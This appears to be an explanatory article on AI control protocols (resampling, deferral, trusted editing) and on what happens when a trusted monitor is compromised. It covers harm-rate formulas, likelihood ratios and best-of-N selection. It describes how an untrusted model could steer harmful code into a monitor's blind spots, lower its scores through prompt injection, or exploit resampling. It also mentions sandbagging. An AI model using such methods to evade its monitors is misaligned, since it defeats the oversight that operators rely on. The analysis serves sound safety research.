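# Resampling, deferral and trusted editing when the trusted monitor is compromised

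## Three ways to act on a suspicion score

Resampling, deferral and trusted editing are procedures for getting useful work out of an AI model that its operators do not trust. A weaker, trusted model reads each output and scores how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is too high, resampling draws a replacement from the untrusted model, deferral gives the task to the trusted model, and trusted editing has the trusted model rewrite the output. All three depend on the score but use it differently, so a manipulated score damages some more than others.

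Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report on research priorities in AI safety, lists as an open problem how humans and relatively trusted weaker systems can monitor "untrusted smarter systems". Companies also face this problem in their daily work. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's automated code reviewer and start from the position that nobody can assume a code-writing system is trustworthy or correct. Such a system may introduce severe bugs by accident or on purpose.

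### One function, two models

Suppose a company asks an AI model for a function that decides whether a logged-in customer may download an invoice. A sound version checks that the invoice belongs to the customer's account. A harmful version makes the same check but also approves any request with a particular reference number.

The model that writes the function is the untrusted model. The company wants its work because it is the stronger of the two models, but it may produce harmful outputs. The trusted model is weaker, and the company assumes it has no harmful aims of its own. Even if that is true, it can still make mistakes or be misled. The assumption is also unproven in practice, and Singapore AISI calls the unverified alignment of overseer AIs a core research gap.

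The trusted model acts as the monitor when it scores outputs. Monitoring can also cover hardware, prompts and a model's internal computations, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes, but here it always means scoring outputs. The suspicion score is a number, say between 0 and 1, for how likely an output is to be harmful. The company picks a threshold, say 0.5, and any output that scores above it is flagged.

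Thresholds of this kind are standard in selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to answer. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), the system answers when an uncertainty score is at or below the threshold and abstains otherwise. A stricter threshold can make the answers safer, but it leaves more questions unanswered.

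Monitors sometimes flag harmless outputs (false positives) and miss harmful ones (false negatives). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both rates for a working monitor that judges a coding agent's actions before they run. A fast first filter, instructed to lean towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones collected from real sessions. A slower second pass over the actions the filter stopped cut false positives to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Both miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 dangerous actions.

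Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, ran a similar test on AI models that audit the work logs of other models. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest auditors caught around 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. These rates can illustrate how a monitor might perform on functions, although they were measured on work logs. If the company sets 1,000 tasks and the untrusted model's first attempt is harmful on 20 of them, the monitor flags 16 of the 20 and misses 4. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless functions, so about three in four of its 65 flags fall on harmless code.

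The three protocols help only if the suspicion score arrives before the code is released. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), which reports on an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, describes monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI that runs after a coding session has ended. By the time this monitoring produces a score, colleagues may already have merged the code. The score can then serve as a warning, but it is too late to replace the output before release.

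### What goes out in place of the flagged output

In resampling, the system draws further versions of the function from the untrusted model, the monitor scores them, and the system releases the version with the lowest score. Some operators might draw n outputs for every task, others only after a flag. The scores matter mainly for ranking the candidates. This is a form of best-of-N sampling, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) adds that more candidates improve the final answer only if they are diverse and the selector is reliable. Quality stays near the strong model's level because that model writes everything released. Resampling requires more computation, and *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) puts the cost of n complete attempts by a coding agent at about n times the cost of one, plus the verifier. With n = 5, the invoice company pays for 5,000 functions instead of 1,000,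 or for 1,260 if it draws four more only on the 65 flagged tasks.

Deferral discards the flagged function and releases the trusted model's own attempt at the task. The system only checks whether the score is above the threshold. The name comes from research on learning to defer. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) describes systems that pass uncertain cases to a more accurate and more expensive expert. Here the case goes to the less able model instead, which takes little computation but lowers quality. Most of this loss is unnecessary, because 49 of the 65 functions that the weaker model would replace were already harmless.

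In trusted editing, the trusted model rewrites the flagged function to remove anything that may be harmful, and the edited version replaces the original. If the edit works, it keeps the account check and removes the branch for the special reference number. Here too, the flag is enough to decide whether to edit, but an editor can use more information than a score. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) distinguishes feedback for choosing among finished solutions from feedback for revising one. Its system provides a verdict for choosing, and for revising it adds a diagnosis of the particular program and counterexamples. Editing requires one pass of the trusted model over the task and the code. The quality of the result should fall between that of the two models, depending on how much of the original code the editor discards.

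The usual reason to expect a weaker model to repair code it could not have written is that checking takes less work than writing. Trębacz and colleagues found some support for this at OpenAI, where the reviewer caught a large share of known severe problems using a small fraction of the tokens the writer had used. But that reviewer was the same underlying model as the writer, so the result does not show that a weaker model could do the same. Its catch rate also fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code as the budget shrank. An editor must repair faults as well as find them.

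None of the three protocols needs a person to review each flag, which is a large part of their appeal. According to Help Net Security, the human reviewers in Anthropic's monitoring pipeline review about thirty summaries a week. At one flag per summary, the 65 flags above would take them about two weeks. People are also poor at catching dangerous actions when approval requests come in a stream. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests, and 13.6% of them stopped it. The automated monitor stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, so the study is evidence about tired approvers and provides little evidence about an expert who reviews a few serious flags.

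Removing the human check also changes where the threshold should be. Trębacz and colleagues treat a reviewer's warning as worth raising when the expected saving from a correct warning exceeds the cost of a human check plus the expected damage from a false alarm. Automatic replacement eliminates the cost of the human check, and a false alarm leads to a few extra draws or a somewhat worse function, so the company can flag more functions.

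### Harm rate and the two comparisons

Let p be the share of the untrusted model's outputs that are harmful. In the example, p is 2%. The harm rate is the share of tasks on which a harmful output goes out, so with no protocol it equals p. A protocol adds safety if it lowers the harm rate below p.

The harm rate is a share of all tasks, including those whose output is withheld. Research on selective prediction usually reports a different quantity. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) defines coverage as the share of questions that get an answer, and selective risk as the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a company has 1,000 functions, 20 of them harmful, and withholds any that its monitor flags. If the monitor flags 480 harmless functions and none of the harmful ones, 520 functions go out and 20 of those are harmful, so the selective risk is 3.8%. The harm rate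 is 2%, the same as without the monitor, even though the company has withheld nearly half its output.

Beating p is a low bar, because the company could simply have withheld every flagged output and released nothing in its place. Output filters are already common, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systems that combine them with other safeguards as increasingly deployed. The second comparison is therefore with blocking. In the example, blocking leaves only the 4 harmful functions that the monitor missed, for a harm rate of 0.4%.

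Now suppose the company replaces the 65 flagged functions by any of the three methods, and 5 of the replacements are harmful. This could happen under resampling because the untrusted model repeatedly writes harmful code for some tasks. An editor may leave the bad branch in, and a weak substitute may write a security hole by mistake. The total is 4 + 5 = 9 harmful releases, a harm rate of 0.9%. This is less than half the harm from doing nothing, but more than twice the harm from blocking.

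The general relation, for any protocol that touches only flagged outputs, is

harm rate = p × (share of harmful outputs that get no flag) + (share of all outputs that get a flag) × (share of replacements that are harmful).

Blocking at the same threshold leaves only the first term. The second term cannot be negative, so a protocol of this type can at best match blocking on harm. Improving on p is easier, because the protocol adds safety whenever harm is rarer among the replacements than among the flagged outputs they replace. In the example, 16 of the 65 flagged functions were harmful, so the company would be better off than with no protocol if up to 15 replacements were harmful, and worse off if 17 were.

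Resampling on every task is an exception, since it can also replace unflagged outputs. If the first function is harmful and scores 0.4, blocking lets it through, while a system that draws five functions and releases the lowest-scoring one may find a harmless one at 0.1. This form of resampling can therefore beat blocking when the monitor is good, but with a bad monitor it can replace a harmless first draw with a harmful one.

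Harm rate alone can't determine which protocol to use, because a company that blocked every function would have a harm rate of zero but no software. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses a utility score that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives nothing for silence. The same approach works here if any harmless function counts as a success, though this makes deferral and editing look slightly better than they are. Compared with blocking, the replacement protocol delivers 60 more harmless functions and 5 more harmful ones, so it is the better choice if the harm from one harmful release is smaller than the benefit of twelve completed tasks. That may well be true for an internal formatting script, but it almost certainly isn't for the function that protects customers' invoices. There, the company should block and have a person write the 65 functions that blocking withholds.

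Deployed systems make the comparison harder, because what their developers call blocking often includes another attempt. Anthropic's monitor returns a denial to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer route. A human is brought in only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count for a similar system at OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer and 7 were refused. The agent continued by another path after 4 of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other 3. Those 4 second attempts resemble resampling, except that the model knows why its first attempt failed. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists blocking and resampling as separate safeguards. Counting harm requires keeping them separate,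 so in this section and the ones that follow, blocking means that nothing goes out.

### The trusted model's separate jobs

The trusted model scores the untrusted model's code in all three protocols. In resampling it does nothing else, so its score is the only check on the untrusted model's candidates before one is released. In deferral it can also do the task in the untrusted model's place, and in trusted editing it can edit the untrusted model's code. In both, the trusted model therefore contributes to the released code as well as scoring the untrusted model's work.

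A monitor is compromised when the model it judges can influence its scores. That influence may affect some of the trusted model's jobs and not others, depending largely on what each job requires it to read. Scoring requires reading the untrusted model's function. Writing a substitute does not, because the task description is enough. Editing requires reading the function closely and then keeping most of it.

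Operators can limit the monitor's input. Anthropic, for instance, removes the agent's explanations from the record before the monitor reads it, so that they cannot lead the monitor to a bad decision. Operators could also remove these explanations, including code comments, from an editor's input, but they would have to leave the code itself because the editor has to repair it.

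## What it means for a monitor to be compromised

A monitor is compromised if the untrusted model can lower the score of a harmful output while leaving the harm in place. Every monitor makes mistakes, and most of them have nothing to do with compromise. The monitor in the invoice example missed 4 of 20 harmful functions without any interference. Influence over the scores is not enough to show compromise, because the untrusted model always has some influence over the score of its own work. If it leaves out the harmful branch, the score should fall, and the monitor is then working as intended.

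A monitor's scores can be wrong because of random error, a fixed blind spot, influence from some harmful outputs, or a reversal of the whole scale. Random error and blind spots are ordinary faults, but a monitor is compromised if harmful outputs influence its scores. A monitor with a reversed scale may or may not be compromised, depending on what reversed it.

### Random error and blind spots

A monitor with random error may score the same output differently from one run to the next. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to pick the better answer in each of 29 pairs, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts went against its own majority. Yagubyan had chosen answers of nearly equal quality, so the rate should be lower for obvious sabotage. Repetition largely corrects this error, since a majority vote over 11 runs matched the majority verdict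 of all 50 about 95% of the time.

A flag also remains evidence of harm when the monitor's errors are random. Suppose a monitor flags a share T of harmful outputs and a smaller share F of harmless ones, and a fault then flips each verdict independently with probability η. The new shares are η + (1 − 2η)T and η + (1 − 2η)F, so the gap between them shrinks from T − F to (1 − 2η)(T − F). As long as η is below one half, the monitor still flags harmful outputs more often than harmless ones. With η = 0.1, a monitor that caught 80% of harmful outputs would still catch 74%. Its false alarm rate would change more, rising from 5% of harmless outputs to 14%. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, describes a similar result for training data, where independent random flips of the labels preserve the expected ordering of the candidate rules that a learner compares.

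A fixed blind spot is a kind of harm that the monitor misses every time. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders and has a built-in AI judge that checks its conversations. The system's automatic gate caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that human reviewers confirmed in one batch, and none of the 23 confirmed defects in a batch of 100 conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about mishandled confirmations or shopping carts, but its scoring sheet covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and 113 of those notes ended up under brand voice. The gate did not use these scores, because its developers had connected it only to crashes and a few hard checks.

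Nobody had attacked this system, and running the judge again would not have helped. More generally, an AI judge can repeat the same wrong score indefinitely, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people.

A monitor's blind spot becomes a compromise when the untrusted model can concentrate its harmful outputs there. Suppose a monitor always misses faults in the handling of dates. The company can estimate its losses from past cases as long as harmful functions involve dates as often as before, but those cases no longer put a limit on losses if the untrusted model can shift its harmful code towards dates. The shift doesn't have to be planned. Training that rewards low suspicion scores could also cause it, and the scores would be just as misleading.

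### Influence and inversion

The untrusted model's influence changes which outputs the monitor gets wrong, and that can matter far more than the number of errors. Suppose a monitor makes ten extra errors in a batch of 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are harmful. If the errors are random, the monitor misjudges about one extra harmful output in every five batches. But all ten errors can be on harmful outputs if the untrusted model chooses them. Let c be the share of harmful outputs that a compromised monitor scores as the least suspicious. In this second case, c = 10/20 = 0.5.

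Learning theory has long distinguished random errors from errors chosen by an adversary. Under random classification noise, as *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) defines it, each training example independently has some chance below one half of carrying the wrong label. Under malicious noise, each example independently has some chance of coming under the control of an adversary, who can replace it with anything. Diochnos adds that an adversary with a fairly modest budget can lead a standard learning method to a catastrophically bad rule. These results concern training data and apply to a monitor's scores only by analogy, but the distinction matters in both cases because an error rate doesn't show who chose the errors.

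On an inverted scale, harmful outputs score low and harmless ones score high. An honest judge should rarely score this way. Tcheuko and Samuelson (2013), in *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model*, consider radiologists who rate scans for signs of disease. When a lesion is barely visible, the worst they can do is guess, which gives diseased and healthy scans low ratings equally often. They have no reason to reserve their lowest ratings for diseased scans. An AI monitor is less predictable than a radiologist, and it might honestly give harmful code a low score because the code is tidy and well documented. Still, the difficulty of the task doesn't explain scores that are worse than guessing.

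A monitor's scores may be inverted because a programmer swapped the two ends of the scale. This mistake isn't compromise, and it is easy to fix because inverted scores contain as much information as correct ones. A company that tests the monitor on a few known cases will see the reversal and can read the scores the other way round. The untrusted model could invert the whole scale only if it also controlled the scores of its harmless outputs, so the more realistic worry is that it influences only some of the scores.

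Partial influence is also harder to find by testing. Compromise depends on what the untrusted model can do, even if it hasn't done it yet. A company that tests its monitor on harmful code from its own engineers measures random error and blind spots, but learns very little about influence unless the engineers try to influence the monitor.

### Why a language model can be misled by the text it judges

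Anything a language model reads can influence it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, guidance by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, attributes this to the way the models process text. Developers can set up a database so that it never runs what a customer types as a command, but a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives the operator's request and the text under review as one sequence and predicts what comes next.

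The guidance gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs against the requirements of a job. A candidate hides instructions to the model in their CV, and the model may follow them as if the recruiter had written them. Like a monitor, the model reads text from a party with an interest in the result and returns a score that determines what happens to that text.

In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a component with special authority that somebody without that authority can trick into using it. Engineers can usually repair such a component. David C's guidance calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because developers can make the trick harder and limit the damage but probably can't rule it out. They can train a model to prioritize its operator's instructions, or they can mark which part of the input is data, but both measures add a distinction that the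 underlying technology lacks. The guidance concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

The diagnosis still held in mid-2026. The security researcher Ariel Fogel called the problem unsolved for the same reason, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026). A monitor that can use tools and work in several steps has the same problem, because agents inherit the vulnerabilities of the language models they run on, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns.

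Organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) have already found hidden text aimed at AI reviewers in a handful of accepted 2025 papers, according to ICML's *Publication Ethics*, which classes any such attempt to win a favourable review as misconduct. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the organisers tested their own hidden instructions before the 2026 conference, most leading models followed them over 80% of the time, though the organisers did not instruct them to give a better verdict.

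Sometimes the misleading text comes from a third party. For example, a function may have to include a passage from a supplier's file that lowers the monitor's score. If every version of the function must contain the passage, it lowers the scores of harmful and harmless versions alike, and the score becomes less informative for that task. The monitor is not compromised in the sense used here, because the untrusted model has no control over whether the passage appears. If the model can choose when to include it, the monitor is compromised, and a low score may even become a sign of harm.

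The guidance also passes on a rule of thumb that a model reading a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. Taken strictly, this rule would forbid all three protocols, because the monitor's score can release code that the untrusted model has no authority to release. A company that uses a monitor anyway accepts some risk that the untrusted model will influence it. The company can contain part of that risk with design limits that don't depend on the score, but for the rest it has to know when a score is still worth acting on.

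### The likelihood-ratio condition

A suspicion score is useful if higher scores are stronger evidence of harm. The likelihood ratio makes this exact. For any score s,

likelihood ratio at s = P(score is s, given that the output is harmful) ÷ P(score is s, given that the output is harmless).

Doctors read test results in the same way, with diseased and healthy people as the two groups, as *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* explains. If 30% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones score about 0.9, the ratio at 0.9 is 30. Multiplying the odds of harm before the score by this ratio gives the odds after it. If p is 2%, the odds start at 1 to 49 and become 30 to 49, a probability of about 38%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The ratio does not depend on how common the condition is, as *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* points out, so a company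 can use it to compare monitors even when p differs between projects.

The score ranks outputs properly only if the likelihood ratio never falls as suspicion rises. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, describes this condition as what makes it sensible to act on high scores. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, prove that it is equivalent to two others. The first is that the probability of harm never falls as the score rises. The second is that the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper as it moves to the right. This curve plots the share of harmful outputs flagged against the share of harmless outputs flagged as the threshold is lowered. They also quote medical researchers who consider it irrational to act directly on a score that fails this test.

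Flagging outputs requires less of a monitor than ranking them does. Harmful outputs only have to be more likely than harmless ones to score above the threshold. A monitor can therefore violate the condition for ranking at some scores and still produce flags worth acting on.

### A thousand outputs and fifty flags

In this example, 20 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and the company blocks the 50 with the highest scores. This is slightly stricter on false alarms than the earlier example with 65 flags, and fixing the number of flags makes monitors easier to compare. A sound monitor flags 16 harmful outputs and 34 harmless ones, so 4 harmful outputs get through.

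Now let half the harmful outputs receive the lowest possible score. Those 10 all get through. The monitor still catches 80% of the other 10, which is 8, and misses 2, so 12 get through in total. If m is the share of harmful outputs that the monitor would miss without any influence, the harm rate under blocking is

p × (c + (1 − c) × m) = 2% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 1.2%,

three times the 0.4% of the sound monitor. With an uninformative score the 50 flags fall at random and catch one harmful output on average, so 19 get through. With an inverted score, every flag falls on a harmless output and all 20 get through.

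| Monitor | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Harmful outputs released | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 16 | 34 | 4 | 23 |
| Half of harmful outputs misscored | 8 | 42 | 12 | 9.3 |
| Uninformative | 1 | 49 | 19 | 1 |
| Inverted | 0 | 50 | 20 | 0 |

Overall accuracy falls only slightly when the monitor is compromised. The sound monitor judges 962 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, and the monitor that misscores half the harmful ones still judges 946 correctly. The Youden index, which Baranovski uses, shows the damage more clearly. It is the share of harmful outputs flagged minus the share of harmless outputs flagged, and it falls from 0.77 to 0.36. Flagging at random gives zero. The uninformative monitor stops one harmful output, the same number that withholding 50 functions at random would stop on average.

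Research on program repair arrives at a similar minimum from the cost side. Camporese and Massacci (2025), in *Using ML filters to help automated vulnerability repairs*, consider a tool that generates patches for security holes, a fast machine-learning filter that discards unpromising patches, and slow tests that check the rest. They ask when the filter is worth adding. Let π be the share of generated patches that are good, P the filter's precision (the share of patches passing the filter that are good) and R its recall (the share of good patches that it passes). To end up with as many good patches as before, the tool must generate at least 1/R − 1 extra patches for each original one. The filter saves time only if

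time per patch for the filter ≤ time per patch for the tests × (R / P) × (P − π).

If P is no higher than π, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and even an instant filter saves nothing. In the invoice example, π is 98%. Of the 950 functions that a sound monitor leaves unflagged, 99.6% are harmless. With half the harmful outputs misscored, the figure is 98.7%, which still passes the test. The uninformative monitor gives exactly 98% and the inverted one 97.9%, so both fail. The sound monitor's recall is 96.5%, meaning it leaves that share of the harmless functions unflagged, and the company would need about 36 extra functions to make up for the harmless ones it flags.

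Precision and recall, which the formula treats as fixed, can fall sharply even without an adversary. Camporese and Massacci list results for VulDeePecker, a tool that detects vulnerable code. In one dataset 87% of its alarms were right, but in another, made up of real-world vulnerabilities, only 11% were. Vulnerable code was rarer in the second dataset, which would lower the percentage on its own, but the likelihood ratio of an alarm, calculated from the rates they give, also fell from about 17 to about 1.3. A monitor's test results are therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on new kinds of code, and weaker still for code from a model that can influence the score.

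The table also doesn't show which part of the score range is unreliable. In the case where half the harmful outputs get the lowest score, suppose 40 harmless outputs get it too. The 50 flagged outputs then contain 8 harmful ones, or 16%. The 900 in the middle contain 2, or about 0.2%. The 50 with the lowest score contain 10, or 20%. The likelihood ratio is 12 for the lowest score, 0.11 for the middle and 9.3 for the flagged outputs. A flag is still good evidence of harm, but the outputs the monitor rates safest are slightly more likely to be harmful than the flagged ones.

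When a score's likelihood ratio falls where it should rise, the standard statistical repair is to merge neighbouring ratings until the ratio rises throughout. Tcheuko and Samuelson do this on the assumption that honest radiologists produce such dips only by chance in small samples. In this example, the repair merges the bottom 50 outputs with the middle 900, leaving one unflagged group in which 12 of 950 outputs, or 1.3%, are harmful. The company can still act on a flag, but it no longer has a reason to prefer one unflagged output to another. If it also attributes the dip to chance, it discards its best evidence that something is causing harmful outputs to get the lowest score, which is the score that resampling selects for.

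## How resampling can give an attacker more chances

Resampling selects the output with the lowest score, so extra draws can lower the harm rate, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on the errors in the scores. Suppose first that the system draws n outputs for every task and always releases one, and that each draw is independently harmful with probability p.

### Perfect, uninformative and inverted scores

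A perfect score ranks every harmless output as less suspicious than every harmful one. The system then releases a harmful output only when all n draws are harmful, so the harm rate is p^n. If p is 50%, the harm rate is 12.5% with three draws and about 3% with five.

If the score is uninformative, picking the lowest is the same as picking at random. The harm rate stays at p for any n, so the extra draws use compute without making the company any safer.

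With an inverted score, the protocol will select a harmful draw whenever there is one, because it will look less suspicious than all the harmless ones. The chance that none of the n draws is harmful is (1 − p)^n, so the harm rate is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In the invoice example, where p is 2%, five draws per task would raise the harm rate to 9.6%, or 96 harmful functions in 1,000 instead of 20. The increase comes entirely from the selection, since the untrusted model writes harmful code no more often than before.

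### Some harmful outputs get the lowest score

A wholly inverted score is unlikely, so suppose instead that a compromised monitor gives the lowest score to a share c of harmful outputs and ranks everything else correctly. Each draw then belongs to one of three groups, listed from least to most suspicious:

- misscored harmful outputs, with probability pc
- harmless outputs, with probability 1 − p
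- correctly scored harmful outputs, with probability p(1 − c)

The system releases harm in two situations. Either at least one draw is a misscored harmful output, which has probability 1 − (1 − pc)^n, or all n draws are correctly scored harmful outputs, which has probability (p(1 − c))^n. The two can't happen together, so their probabilities add:

harm rate = 1 − (1 − pc)^n + (p(1 − c))^n.

Setting c to 0 gives the formula for a perfect score, and setting it to 1 gives the one for an inverted score. The table uses p = 0.5, and c = 0.2 in the last column.

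| Draws (n) | Perfect | Uninformative | Inverted | One in five harmful outputs misscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% | 87.5% | 33.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 50% | 96.9% | 42% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 50% | 99.2% | 52% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% | 65% |

In the last column, resampling helps at first, works best with three draws, and is worse than no protocol with seven or more. An extra draw rescues a task if every earlier draw was harmful and correctly scored and the new one is harmless. It spoils a task if the system was about to release a harmless output and the new draw is harmful but misscored. The second draw rescues 20% of tasks and spoils 5%, and the third rescues 8% and spoils 6.5%. The fourth spoils more than it rescues, 6.65% against 3.2%, because the share of tasks that still need rescuing shrinks quickly while each new draw has the same 10% chance of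 being harmful and misscored.

Under this formula, taking two draws instead of one changes the harm rate by p(1 − p)(2c − 1), which is negative only when c is below one half. So if the monitor misscores half or more of the harmful outputs, a second draw does not reduce harm, whatever p is.

Blocking does better than resampling throughout this example. The only harmful outputs it would release are the misscored ones, so its harm rate would be pc, or 10%. The lowest harm rate with resampling is 33.5%, partly because the system must always release something. Withholding the output when every draw looks suspicious would remove the last term of the formula, but the remaining term would still be at least pc.

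### Rare harm and the 1/c rule

When harm is rare, the draws for a task are almost never all harmful, so the last term of the formula is close to zero. The rest is approximately npc when npc is small, and npc exceeds p when n exceeds 1/c. Resampling therefore becomes worse than not resampling after about five draws if the monitor misscores one harmful output in five, and after about twenty if it misscores one in twenty. The limit is somewhat higher when harm is common, which is why the table's crossover comes at seven draws rather than six.

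The rule doesn't depend on p, so a low rate of harm from the model doesn't make a large n safe. In the invoice example with c = 0.2, two draws per task give a harm rate of 0.8%, five give just under 2%, and ten give 3.9%. With c = 0.5, two draws give about the original 2% and five give 4.9%.

These figures apply when the company draws n functions for every task. Drawing more only after a flag is much safer because it leaves most harmless first attempts alone. Suppose the monitor flags 65 of 1,000 first attempts, as before, and misses 4 harmful ones, which get the lowest score. The company draws four more functions for each flagged task and releases the least suspicious. Each set of four has about a 1.6% chance of including a misscored harmful function, so the 65 replacements add about one harmful release to the 4 that the monitor missed. That makes about five harmful releases, compared with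 about 20 if the company draws five functions for every task. The company would have to draw around seventy extra functions per flag before it released more harmful functions than it would with no protocol.

When harmless outputs also share the lowest score, the harm rate rises more slowly with extra draws. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for scores that fall into groups, with ties broken at random. As the number of draws grows, the result approaches the average quality of the best-scoring group. In the earlier example, 10 harmful and 40 harmless outputs in 1,000 shared the lowest score, so that group is 20% harmful. The formula gives a harm rate of 2.2% with two draws, 4.7% with five and 8.2% with ten, levelling off at 20%. If the 10 harmful outputs had the lowest score to themselves, the rate would eventually approach 100%.

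### Retrying until an output passes

A company can set a threshold and resample until an output scores below it, instead of ranking several outputs. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses this rule, called rejection sampling, alongside best-of-N selection. With unlimited retries, the chance that a released output is harmful equals the fraction of harmful outputs among all those that would score below the threshold.

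Suppose each draw has a 50% chance of being harmful (p = 50%), and that harmful outputs pass 20% of the time and harmless ones 90%. Out of 100 draws, an average of 10 are harmful and pass, and 45 are harmless and pass. The harm rate is 10/55, or 18%, and each task takes 1.8 draws on average. Blocking instead of resampling gives a harm rate of 10%, and using no protocol gives 50%.

Harmful outputs also make up 18% of what blocking releases. Its harm rate per task is lower only because it releases nothing on 45 tasks in 100. Retrying releases outputs on those tasks too, and the same share of them are harmful, so per 100 tasks the company gets about 37 more harmless outputs and 8 more harmful ones. Retrying is worthwhile if the harm from one harmful release is less than the value of four and a half completed tasks.

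If the company stops after a fixed number of attempts, n, and then withholds the output, the harm rate lies between these figures. Iyengar proves a formula for choosing among accepted answers that also covers this case, and it gives a harm rate of 18% × (1 − 0.45^n). The rate is 10% for one attempt, 14.5% for two and 16.5% for three. Further attempts raise it towards 18% but never above.

This ceiling is the main advantage over releasing the lowest-scoring output. A harmful output with an exceptionally low score has no advantage over one that barely passes. Even if the untrusted model could get every harmful output past the threshold, the harm rate would be 0.5/0.95, or 53%, only slightly above the 50% with no protocol. If the model had the same influence over scores, releasing the lowest-scoring output could give a harm rate close to 100%.

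The advantage depends on a lenient threshold. In the example with 50 outputs at the lowest score, a company that accepts anything unflagged has a harm rate of 1.3%. If it accepts only the lowest score, it needs about twenty draws per task and its harm rate rises to 20%, the level that best-of-N selection approaches. This agrees with a general result of Dorner and colleagues that, under weak assumptions, retrying is more accurate than best-of-N for the same average computation, but the two converge as computation grows. A stricter threshold is safer only if outputs with lower scores are less harmful.

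### Why the extreme scores matter most

The damage from a few misscored outputs is a special case of a general result about best-of-N selection. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study reward models, which are models trained to score the quality of answers. They replace each answer's score with its rank u among the possible answers to the same prompt, from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at rank u. The expected quality of the best-scoring of N answers is then

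V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

All N answers rank below u with probability u^N, and the derivative of this, the weight N u^(N−1), is the probability density of the highest rank. With one draw, the weight is the same at every rank. As N grows, the weight concentrates near u = 1. With 64 draws, the highest-ranked answer comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time.

The identity also gives the harm rate, V(N), if rank 1 is the least suspicious output and Q(u) is the probability of harm at rank u. In the mixed case, Q is 1 for the least suspicious share pc, 0 for the harmless outputs and 1 for the rest, and the integral gives the formula derived above. Only the ranks matter, so a company gains nothing by rescaling the scores without changing their order.

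Gui and colleagues also show how many draws it takes to expose a fault at the top of the ranking. If the fault affects only the top share δ of outputs, it can change the result by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the range of possible quality, so it has little effect until N approaches 1/δ. In the invoice example with c = 0.2, misscored harmful functions are 0.4% of all outputs, so 1/δ is 250. At 250 draws, misscored functions win on most tasks. The 1/c rule sets a much lower limit of five draws because misscored functions already win on about 2% of tasks at that point, which is as much harm as the company had without a protocol.

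Results at a small n are therefore weak evidence about results at a large n. A company that measured the harm rate in the table's last column at one, two and three draws would see it fall from 50% to 35% and then to 33.5%, and could not tell from those measurements that it would reach 65% at ten. Dorner and colleagues prove that, when the shape of the ROC curve is unrestricted, systems with identical accuracy up to a given computing budget can eventually reach any accuracy from 0 to 1. Gui and colleagues similarly prove that no finite set of scored answers can rule out a later decline.

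Their tests suggest that such faults are uncommon in ordinary reward models but do occur in code. They examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving Python programming, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than answers in general. With one of those models, Starling-7B, releasing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than releasing one at random. The wrong programs with high scores tended to look polished. They were longer than other wrong programs, and more of them had valid syntax and a description of the function.

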